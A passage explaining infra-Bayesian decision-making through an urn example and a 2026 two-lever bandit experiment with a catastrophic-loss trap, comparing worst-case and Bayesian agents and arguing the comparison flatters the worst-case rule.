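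Infra-Bayesianism also has its own way of keeping plans consistent. In Al-Najjar and Weinstein's urn, a third of the balls are black, and a maxmin agent with a ticket on yellow planned to add one on red. After learning that the ball wasn't yellow, it switched to black. An infra-Bayesian agent remembers its expected winnings from yellow under each distribution, which are $10y$ if yellow has probability $y$ and a ticket pays 10. Adding a ticket on red is then worth $10(\tfrac23 - y) + 10y \approx 6.67$, while adding one on black is worth $\tfrac{10}{3} + 10y$, which is 3.33 at worst, so the agent keeps to red. In Siniscalchi's terms, it preserves dynamic consistency by giving up consequentialism, since a ticket that has already lost still affects its choice.

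### A bandit with a trap

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind. In one experiment, the agent knows only the two ranges for levers A and B. It always pulls B, however well A has done so far, because the odds might change at any moment. They acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would make the same choice.

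In the more informative experiment, one lever gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, it has nothing else to learn. In a risky world, the agent sometimes loses 1,000 when it pulls the better lever. The regret figures imply 100 rounds per run and a 1% chance of this loss on each pull of that lever. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which lever is better but none to whether the world is risky. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always take the action with the highest expected reward.

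| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 65% | 610 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent learns which lever yields more points and then avoids it. In mostly safe worlds, it therefore gives up nearly all of the 40 points it could have gained over an agent that always pulls the worse lever.

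The comparison favors the worst-case rule because the Bayesian agent it beats is confident and wrong. Pulling the better lever gains 0.4 on average in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one, so a Bayesian agent that knows which lever is better should avoid it when the chance of a risky world exceeds 4%. A Bayesian agent that initially put that chance at 10% would have been about as careful as the infra-Bayesian agent.

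The experiment measures caution but can't measure accumulation. Nothing the agent earns in one round changes what it can do in the next, so it has no stock to build up or options to preserve. Aryal and colleagues are working on decisions with several steps, where an agent like the farmer could choose whether to fill its barn.
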